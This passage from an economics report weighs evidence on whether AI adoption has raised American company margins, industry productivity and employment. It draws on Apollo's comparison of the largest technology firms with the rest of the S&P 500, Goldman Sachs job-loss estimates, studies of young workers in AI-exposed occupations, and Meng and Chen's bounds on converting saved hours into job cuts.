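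The median margin doesn't dip, so a few very bad results may explain the lower average. One pilot-stage company lost 8.5 times its revenue in one year. That result alone lowers the average margin across the 975 pilot-stage observations by about 0.9 percentage points, nearly half of the gap between pilot-stage companies and those that reported no AI.

The gain of 12.6 points outside technology rises to 15.0 points in the stricter comparison, but it comes from only 19 companies. Yu and colleagues suggest that less digitised companies have more left to automate, or that the companies with the most to gain adopted most aggressively. With so few companies, unrelated events can greatly affect the results. In the same study, deep adopters outside technology had share valuations about 21% lower than before they adopted, but leaving out two companies reduced the drop to 12%. One of them, Align Technology,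 had suffered from weak demand for non-essential dental treatment.

### Apollo's comparison of seven companies with the other 493

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compares the "Magnificent Seven" (Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Tesla) with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. His *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* (October 2026) puts the financial payoff for corporate America outside technology at zero. Inflation-adjusted revenue per employee and profit margins were rising at the seven and flat at the other 493, according to TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026). Radar Digital's *Apollo economist questions AI's financial return in companies* (2026) puts margins at almost 30% for the seven and close to 10% for the rest. Kedrosky's *Nine Charts on the AI Boom* (2026) dates the flat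 revenue per employee back to 2019 and attributes the rise at the largest technology companies to layoffs as well as AI use.

In June, Slok (2026), in *Still Waiting for AI to Trickle Down*, found revenue per employee rising at the seven and falling at small listed companies. Duprey (2026), in *Are the AI Boom's Benefits a Big Tech Monopoly?*, gives the figures as a 20% rise since 2023 to $270,000 for the seven, and a 14% fall to $122,000 for the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies. The $270,000 is probably for a single quarter, since the typical company in Yu and colleagues' data had annual revenue of more than $500,000 per employee.

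The seven are a poor test of whether AI makes companies more productive, because several of them sell it. If the other 493 companies bought $100bn of AI services from the seven and got nothing useful in return, the revenue of the seven would rise by $100bn while their headcount hardly changed, so their revenue per employee would go up. The 493 would have the same revenue and staff but $100bn less profit. Apollo's chart of revenue per employee would look the same, even though AI had not helped the companies that bought it. Apollo (2026) also observed in August, much as Covello had argued, that profit margins in AI are higher further from the end customer.

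The flat line for the 493 is more informative, but it doesn't show that AI was useless to them. If a company pays for AI and its margin stays the same, the AI may have covered its cost, or the cost may be too small to affect the margin. The median company in Ramp's data spends $137 a year per person on tokens, which is less than 0.03% of revenue at a company with $500,000 in revenue per employee.

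Other influences on margins are far larger than AI's. Slok (2026) reports in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* that health care margins have halved since 2015, while margins have stayed near 6% in consumer staples and 8% in consumer discretionary. Most of that period came before generative AI, so those trends could have hidden the effect of even a useful tool.

### What revenue per employee leaves out

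Competition can hide a productivity gain in company accounts, because lower prices reduce revenue per employee. If every company in an industry becomes 25% more productive and cuts its prices by 20%, revenue per employee stays the same.

Inflation has the opposite effect. Slok (2026), in *The Daily Spark*, put nominal GDP growth at about 6% in early November, part of which is rising prices. Apollo's figures are adjusted for inflation. Yu and colleagues compare companies within the same year, which removes the effect of general inflation but not of price changes in a single industry. If oil becomes 30% more expensive, an oil producer's revenue per employee rises by about 30%, whatever it does with AI.

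A company that outsources a tenth of its jobs and keeps its sales has 11% more revenue per employee. Buying AI to replace staff has the same effect. If the 100-person company dismissed 20 people and spent the $2.4m saved in wages on AI, its revenue per employee would rise by 25%, although its sales and profit would be unchanged. Value added per employee, which subtracts what a company buys from others, would avoid this problem, but few American companies publish the figures needed to calculate it.

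### Delayed gains or no gains

In February Slok wrote, in a note quoted by Fortune (2026), "Maybe there is a J-curve effect for AI", then added "Maybe not." In July Slok told Fortune (2026) that regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into existing processes slow companies outside technology, so returns may come eventually but later than share prices assume. That would be a problem for investors even if AI works. In *AI*, a June note, Slok (2026) argued that the value of AI companies rests entirely on the promise that margins at the 493 will rise.

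The adoption scores provide some support for the idea that AI's gains are delayed. In 2025 almost half of the companies outside technology and finance were at the pilot stage, at which Yu and colleagues estimate margins are lowest, and only 5.7% had reached deep integration. Weighting each level's estimated margin difference by its share of companies gives an average effect of about −0.6 percentage points, which would be hard to see in a margin of around 10%. If every pilot had reached production, the average would be about +1.8 points. This calculation treats correlations as causes and relies on the uncertain dip at the pilot stage, so it only illustrates how average margins could stay flat while large gains are still developing. The economist Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs also expects AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits, according to TechSpot.

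The technology companies are the best evidence that the gains from AI are not simply delayed, because they adopted it years earlier than the rest and should have seen gains first. Half of them had integrated AI deeply by 2025, yet the group's estimated revenue per employee was lower at every level of adoption than before adoption. But many of these companies hired heavily during the pandemic, which could also have lowered revenue per employee. Much of their early adoption also involved older forms of machine learning, which may be a poor guide to what agents can do.

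By October Slok had become more sceptical. According to TechSpot, Slok compares AI to a powerful calculator and argues that businesses depend on judgement, trust and accountability, which AI doesn't understand. Slok also reports that mainstream companies had started to treat tokens as a cost to control, while venture-backed ones kept increasing their spending. Slok's point about judgement is a good reason to expect smaller gains, but not zero gains, since drafting and analysis take many hours even in jobs that depend on judgement.

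The idea that AI's gains are delayed can be tested only by setting a date for when they should arrive. The annual reports for 2026, most of which will appear in early 2027, will be the first to cover a full year in which companies could buy capable agents. If AI raises margins as companies move from pilots to production, margins at the 493 should start to rise in those reports or the following year's. If margins stay flat, either the gains are small or competition has already forced companies to pass them on to customers, and company accounts can't show which.

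## What industry and occupation statistics show

Unlike company data, industry statistics do not count clients won from a competitor in the same industry as growth, because the gain and the loss cancel out in the total. But government statistics on output and payrolls do not record who uses AI. Researchers therefore rank industries or occupations by exposure, the share of their tasks that AI could do or that people already use it for. They then check whether the most exposed ones have changed differently since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Exposed industries are mostly office industries, which also differ from the rest in how much they hired during the pandemic, how they respond to interest rates and how many of their staff work from home. Any of these differences can be mistaken for an effect of AI.

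### Output and jobs in the information sector

The American information sector includes software publishing, telecoms and data processing. From the last quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2026, its output grew by 35% after inflation while its employment fell by 10%, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). Output per job therefore rose by 50% (1.35 / 0.90 = 1.5).

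The identity from the first section splits this rise into its two sources. With logarithms the split is exact, even for changes this large:

ln(1.35 / 0.90) = ln 1.35 − ln 0.90, or 0.405 = 0.300 + 0.105

About three-quarters of the rise in output per worker came from more output and one-quarter from fewer workers. This looks like mostly faster growth, with some labour substitution.

Human Resources Director puts the sector's output per job about 19% above its 2005–22 trend. If the sector was on trend at the end of 2022, the trend alone would have raised output per job by 26% since then (1.5 / 1.19), or almost 7% a year. That trend came from growing output, since the sector had roughly as many employees in 2022 as in 2005. If payrolls had stayed flat again and output had still risen by 35%, output per job would now be only 7% above trend. Smaller payrolls therefore account for more than half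 of the productivity gain above trend.

Productivity growth may also be speeding up. According to Human Resources Director, the St. Louis Fed estimates that the sector's productivity grew 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% for the whole economy. The sector's growth has averaged about 12% a year since late 2022.

However, as with the Magnificent Seven, some of the 35% comes from AI that the sector sold, and those sales are not evidence that its customers became more productive.

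### How widely the gains have spread

Eric Basmajian of EPB Research combined the information, professional services and finance industries, which analysts usually regard as the heaviest users of AI. Output per worker in this group has grown about 5% a year since the end of 2022, up from 2.2% between 2005 and 2022. In the rest of the private economy, growth rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Basmajian concluded that AI's gains were showing up "only in ~15% of jobs", the three industries' share of employment.

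The three AI-heavy industries produce about a quarter of private output, so their acceleration added roughly 0.25 × 2.8 = 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the private economy. The acceleration in other industries was much smaller, but they produce three times as much output, so it added 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4 points. About a third of the total acceleration therefore came from industries that use less AI. Something else was probably raising productivity across the economy, and it may have helped the three AI-heavy industries too.

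In a November 2026 report, summarised by the Chinese news site Sina, Morgan Stanley found that productivity gains were more concentrated. Output per employee grew 2.4% in the year to the second quarter, about twice the average of the past two decades. Twelve industries highly exposed to AI contributed 2.0 percentage points of this, up from 1.4 a year earlier, and all other industries contributed 0.4. The bank largely kept to its earlier view that the gains came mainly from capital deepening (more equipment per worker), not from companies reorganising their work.

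Employment in the twelve industries has now begun to fall, which itself raises output per employee. Morgan Stanley thinks AI is probably behind the job cuts in data processing and software, where output grew quickly while companies cut staff faster, and in credit intermediation, which is mostly commercial banking and mortgage lending. The bank attributes the employment declines in private education and company management to other causes, such as tighter federal regulation and a shrinking young population. Computer manufacturers were hiring faster, although their output and productivity fell. Overall, the bank thinks job cuts contributed far less to productivity growth than rising output did.

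The Kansas City Fed (2026) also found in February that the productivity pickup since 2022 was larger than the pre-pandemic one but limited to fewer industries. In professional services, the gains came mostly from computer systems design and miscellaneous business services. Companies in computer systems design and data processing help build and run other companies' AI, so their growth could come from the investment boom as easily as from their own use of AI.

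One comparison of industries across American states, by Johnston and Makridis and reported in Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, shows a clearly positive result for jobs. Where an industry's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, its output was about 7% higher and its employment about 4% higher. Output per worker was therefore about 3% higher, and more than half of the extra output came with extra staff. Business stealing can distort comparisons between states, though. If an insurer in Connecticut takes customers from one in Ohio, the state figures can show growth in Connecticut even though the country employs no more people in insurance.

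### Other explanations for the productivity gains

*America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that business-sector output per hour grew 2.5% a year between early 2023 and mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% in the technology boom of 1996–2004. The San Francisco Fed estimates that capital investment and heavier use of equipment and labour contributed 1.3 points a year to the recent growth. That is nearly double their earlier contribution, which implies an earlier figure of about 0.7. They therefore account for about 0.6 points of the one-point acceleration. The other 0.4 points come from everything else, including better technology, more skilled staff and any gains from AI that did not require the user to buy equipment.

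Total factor productivity (TFP), adjusted for how intensively companies use their staff and equipment, grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). Economists often revise such estimates, but this one is so low that nearly all of that year's growth in output per worker must have come from other sources, chiefly extra equipment and more intensive use of staff and equipment. The difference matters to investors because growth accounting credits equipment with the output needed to earn its normal return, and only TFP growth leaves anything beyond that for customers, employees or extra profit.

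The Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch found that the rise in American productivity barely registers in Britain, Canada or continental Europe. If the American gains came mainly from using AI, Britain should have some of them, because 71% of British companies used AI in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, compared with 78% in the United States. The gains more likely came from things America has more of, such as data-centre investment and large technology companies. But executives in the same survey thought AI had raised productivity by only 0.29% over three years, and a gain that small would not be visible in any country's statistics.

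Burn-Murdoch also argues that the American rise comes largely from the technology sector and rests on flat or shrinking payrolls, and dates the turn to 2022. Interest rates were rising then, AI agents did not yet exist, and technology companies that had hired too many people in the pandemic had good reason to cut back. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Stephen Brown of Capital Economics accepts this explanation for the earlier cuts but thinks AI is now making a large contribution, because payrolls in information and communication technology kept falling while output boomed.

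Brown's argument gets stronger with time, because an overstaffed industry should stop shrinking once it has cut the excess jobs, and information payrolls were still well down after three and a half years. The argument is not conclusive, because some companies, such as Meta, may be cutting jobs partly to free money for data centres, and payroll statistics don't record the reason for a cut.

### Goldman Sachs's estimates of lost jobs

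Goldman Sachs's economists use the relationship between AI exposure and employment to estimate job losses. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the spring they estimated AI was eliminating about 16,000 American jobs a month, net of those it created, and that by the end of May their estimate was about 11,000. In a note of 22 October, Joseph Briggs put employment in the most exposed industries about 10,000 below its long-run trend over three months. If that figure is a monthly average, like the earlier ones, the total shortfall is 30,000, only about 0.02% of US payrolls.

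Hiring for AI-related construction roughly filled the gap. By early December Goldman counted 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres, Lichtenberg reports. These jobs hold up total employment, but a copywriter who has lost work to AI can't easily take one, and the jobs last only as long as companies keep building.

Goldman has also compared industries by how much AI they use in daily operations, a more direct measure of use than exposure. The October note found that service industries with more AI had higher unemployment, a statistically significant link, and slightly lower employment growth, which was not significant (赵, *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*). Another note, on 26 October, found both links significant across non-manufacturing industries. The employment result is evidently close to the threshold for significance, so it may depend on which industries are included. By December, the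 strategist Sarah Dong considered AI's impact on the labour market "increasingly visible", and Goldman had seen it spread from technology to finance, telecoms and administrative services (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

These job losses save employers little compared with the payback that investors need. If 30,000 missing jobs would each have paid $120,000, employers saved $3.6bn a year in wages. The October note estimates that AI users will have to spend about $1tn a year for suppliers to earn the profits that seem to be built into share prices, an estimate close to the $980bn from the rough calculation earlier.

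Briggs's forecast for AI is based on the effects of earlier technologies. When new technology raised productivity by 1%, the unemployment rate rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points at its peak, and the effect faded after about two years. The cumulative share of workers who lost or left their jobs rose by 0.5 to 0.6 points. Goldman expects AI eventually to raise productivity by 15%, and multiplies 15 by 0.6 to estimate that the transition could displace up to 9% of workers. Many of them would find new jobs quickly, so unemployment would rise by much less.

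Goldman also studied 25 occupations, including proofreaders, travel agents and bank tellers, that it chose because technology had hit them hardest. Employment in these extreme cases fell by an average of 25% in five years, and that of photo processors fell by nearly 60%. The share of workers who left or lost their jobs each year rose in 19 of the 25, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The hiring rate fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. In most of these occupations, therefore, technology reduced employment more by pushing workers out than by slowing hiring.

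Companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns, according to Briggs, cited in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If the 15% gain arrived evenly over ten years, Goldman's ratios imply that unemployment would be at most about a point higher at any time, because each year's effect fades. If a recession concentrated half of the gain in a single year, AI would add two to three points to unemployment on top of the recession's own effect. The absence of mass layoffs in a growing economy is therefore weak evidence about what will happen in the next recession. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that only 23% of American establishments use AI in any of their regular work, and that in November Goldman still expected companies to do little hiring or firing for another year.

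### Young workers in exposed occupations

Statistics by occupation show a larger effect, but mostly for early-career workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, based on GPT-4's ratings of which tasks a language model could help with.

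Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers show no comparable gap, and people aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, so the gap among them hardly affects total employment. Employment grew 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed fifth.

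The gap comes from hiring. Separation rates (the share of staff who leave or lose their jobs) fell for young workers in both exposed and unexposed occupations, but companies hired fewer young people in the exposed ones. This matches Hosseini and Lichtinger's result for companies that recruit AI specialists, but is the opposite of Goldman's historical pattern, in which technology mainly raised separations. Companies may be waiting for a downturn before they dismiss anyone, or much of the fall in hiring may have a cause other than AI.

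The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude, which distinguishes delegating a task to the model from working on it together. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more delegation. The link weakens steadily with age and is close to zero after 40. Collaborative use was associated with about 2 points more growth for workers aged 41 to 49. There is no obvious reason an interest-rate shock would affect occupations differently depending on whether workers delegate to AI or collaborate with it.

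The same study contains several reasons to doubt the size of the effect:

- Education. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so it is hard to separate exposure from education. Adjusting for the graduate share halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 points to 9. In the sample that starts in 2021, it falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant.
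- Earlier trends. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen 30. Of those 30 points, 13 reverse the pandemic boom and 17 take it below its old level.
- Other data. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap for 2022 to 2024 is 2 points, and zero is within the margin of error. In the ADP sample, it is 13. ADP's sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations, although Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, attribute part of the difference to revisions of the survey's population weights.

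Brynjolfsson and colleagues also changed their headline measure. Earlier versions led with an estimate that adjusted for shocks to each firm, which showed a 16% decline in data to September 2025. That estimate still points to a decline but has become more sensitive to technical choices, so they now lead with 19%, a simple comparison without adjustments. They describe the result as an early indicator, not a causal estimate.

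*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses matched records of employers and employees, so it does not rely on data from an unrepresentative payroll company. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the fifth of industry and state combinations most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch, and was stable elsewhere. The number of hires dropped immediately, but the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025 because there were fewer young employees to measure it against. For example, if a company with 100 junior employees cuts its yearly hires from 25 to 20, its junior staff eventually shrinks to 80, and its hiring rate returns to 25% even though it has 20 fewer junior employees.

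Tucker estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the decline, which leaves at least 9 points unexplained. Some of the trends also shifted around the start of the pandemic. The immediate drop is hard to attribute to AI, because few companies can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months of its release. However, Meng and Chen note that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for changes in each firm, the decline becomes statistically detectable only in 2024.

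In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Meng and Chen looked for the same gap in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They found that young workers' relative employment in the most exposed occupations was essentially unchanged. The standard error is about 4 points, so the data are consistent with a fall or rise of up to about 8%. That rules out an average gap of 19% over the period, but ADP's gap widened over time, so its average would be smaller than its latest figure. They also found similar relative declines among young workers around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI.

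| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Tucker | Meng and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | ADP payrolls | Employer records | Household survey |
| Ages | 22–25 | 22–24 | 22–25 |
| Compared by | Occupation | Industry and state | Occupation |
| Data to | June 2026 | Mid-2025 | 2026 |
| Relative change | −19% | −12% | None, within about 8% |

Weak hiring overall also hurts people looking for a first job more than those who already have one. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of their worsening prospects between April 2023 and December 2025 to fewer job openings overall. It attributes a smaller but meaningful share, mostly among new graduates, to demand for AI-related jobs.

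### The missing white-collar jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, compares white-collar employment with its 2005–19 trend. It estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than the 33.4 million the trend would have produced. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown think employers never hired most of the missing workers.

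The estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued. If trend growth in white-collar employment had been 0.3 percentage points a year lower after 2019, for example because the working-age population grew more slowly, almost half of the gap would disappear. The researchers also name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes of the gap. Their evidence on entry-level jobs is more specific to AI. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job adverts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June, while in the broader economy it had hardly changed.

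Even if AI caused the whole gap, the savings would not pay for the data centres. At $120,000 a job, employers would save $180bn a year, less than a fifth of the $1tn in Goldman's note.

Companies could also recover some of the cost of AI through lower pay. Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* and found real wage growth 6.7% lower after 2023 in those where Claude users do the most work, with no detectable effect on employment. They value the loss to workers at $28bn a year. Service workers lost most and top earners lost nothing, which is odd because office staff use the technology most. This may be because the unusually fast pay rises for low-paid workers after the pandemic were ending at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between exposed and unexposed workers.

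### What the studies that find no effect can rule out

Most studies that compare exposed occupations with others, without singling out the young, find no clear decline in employment. Such a result is informative only if the study would have detected a decline that was there. Meng and Chen calculated how large the decline could have been in the most extreme case of labour substitution, in which employers turn every hour that AI saves into a job cut and produce no extra output. The calculation has four steps:

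1. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours. Set against the 1.4% to 2.2% of hours that they reported saving, each hour of AI use saved about 0.36 hours.
2. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, an occupation that used AI for 10% of its hours would lose about 3.6% of its jobs. Meng and Chen call the ratio between the two the response, so full conversion is a response of 0.36, and no effect on jobs is a response of zero.
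3. They assume that AI hours are proportional to exposure. Their figures then imply that the exposed occupations use AI for about 13 percentage points more of their time than the comparison group, and full conversion would reduce their relative employment by about 4.6%.
4. They measure the real change with the Current Population Survey, following a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale. Relative employment in exposed occupations rose by 1.3% between early 2022 and early 2026, with a 95% interval from a 5.0% fall to a 7.6% rise.

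A fall of 5.0% corresponds to a response of about 0.39 (5.0 / 13). The data are therefore consistent with responses up to about 0.39, a range that just includes full conversion, at 0.36.

Two other comparisons, one following a study by Bharat Chandar and one using official statistics on 686 occupations, give the same answer:

| | Budget Lab comparison | Chandar comparison | 686 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
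| Period | Early 2022 to early 2026 | Late 2022 to early 2025 | May 2022 to May 2025 |
| Change in exposed occupations | +1.3% | +0.6% | −0.7% |
| 95% interval | −5.0% to +7.6% | −4.9% to +6.3% | −2.2% to +0.8% |
| Change under full conversion | −4.6% | −3.7% | −1.2% to −1.4% |

The last column gives the change per standard deviation of exposure, so its figures are smaller. The entries for full conversion are approximations derived from Meng and Chen's bounds.

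The Budget Lab comparison comes very close to excluding full conversion. A variant that removes the 2015–19 trend did exclude it when Meng and Chen first estimated the margin of error from 499 random resamples of the data, but no longer did with almost two million resamples.

None of this is evidence that AI has cost jobs. The central estimates in the two survey comparisons are slightly positive, and the intervals also include gains of 6% or more in exposed occupations. But the data are consistent both with companies keeping everybody and with companies turning half of the saved time into job cuts and using the rest to produce more. If all American employers had turned the whole 2.2% time saving into job cuts, the country would have lost about 3.5 million jobs before anyone found new work. That is more than twice the white-collar gap that Burning Glass reports.

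Meng and Chen's most doubtful assumption is that AI hours are proportional to exposure. Full conversion could be ruled out if AI use rose at least 10% more steeply with exposure than this implies. Across 22 broad occupational groups, however, they find that it rises only about a quarter as steeply as they assume, though this estimate is imprecise and may not hold for individual occupations. If it did hold, exposed occupations would use AI for only about 3 percentage points more of their time, and full conversion would reduce their relative employment by about 1%, too little for a survey of this size to detect.

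Exposure to AI also changes as companies rewrite jobs, but most studies give each occupation a fixed score. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to score the tasks in 9.4 million American job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. From the third quarter of 2023, adverts contained fewer tasks that AI could do. About 52% of that decline came from companies advertising different jobs, 39% from companies changing the tasks within similar jobs, and the rest from both together. A company that replaces drafting with client meetings in an analyst's job changes how it uses labour but not its headcount, and neither payroll records nor fixed exposure scores would show the change.

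Meng and Chen recommend that the organisations tracking employment also publish AI hours by occupation. If the estimate for the 686 occupations stayed the same, its standard error would have to fall by 51% to 64% before the data could rule out full conversion of saved hours into job losses. AI use is also rising, and as people save more hours, full conversion would imply larger job losses, which would be easier to detect.
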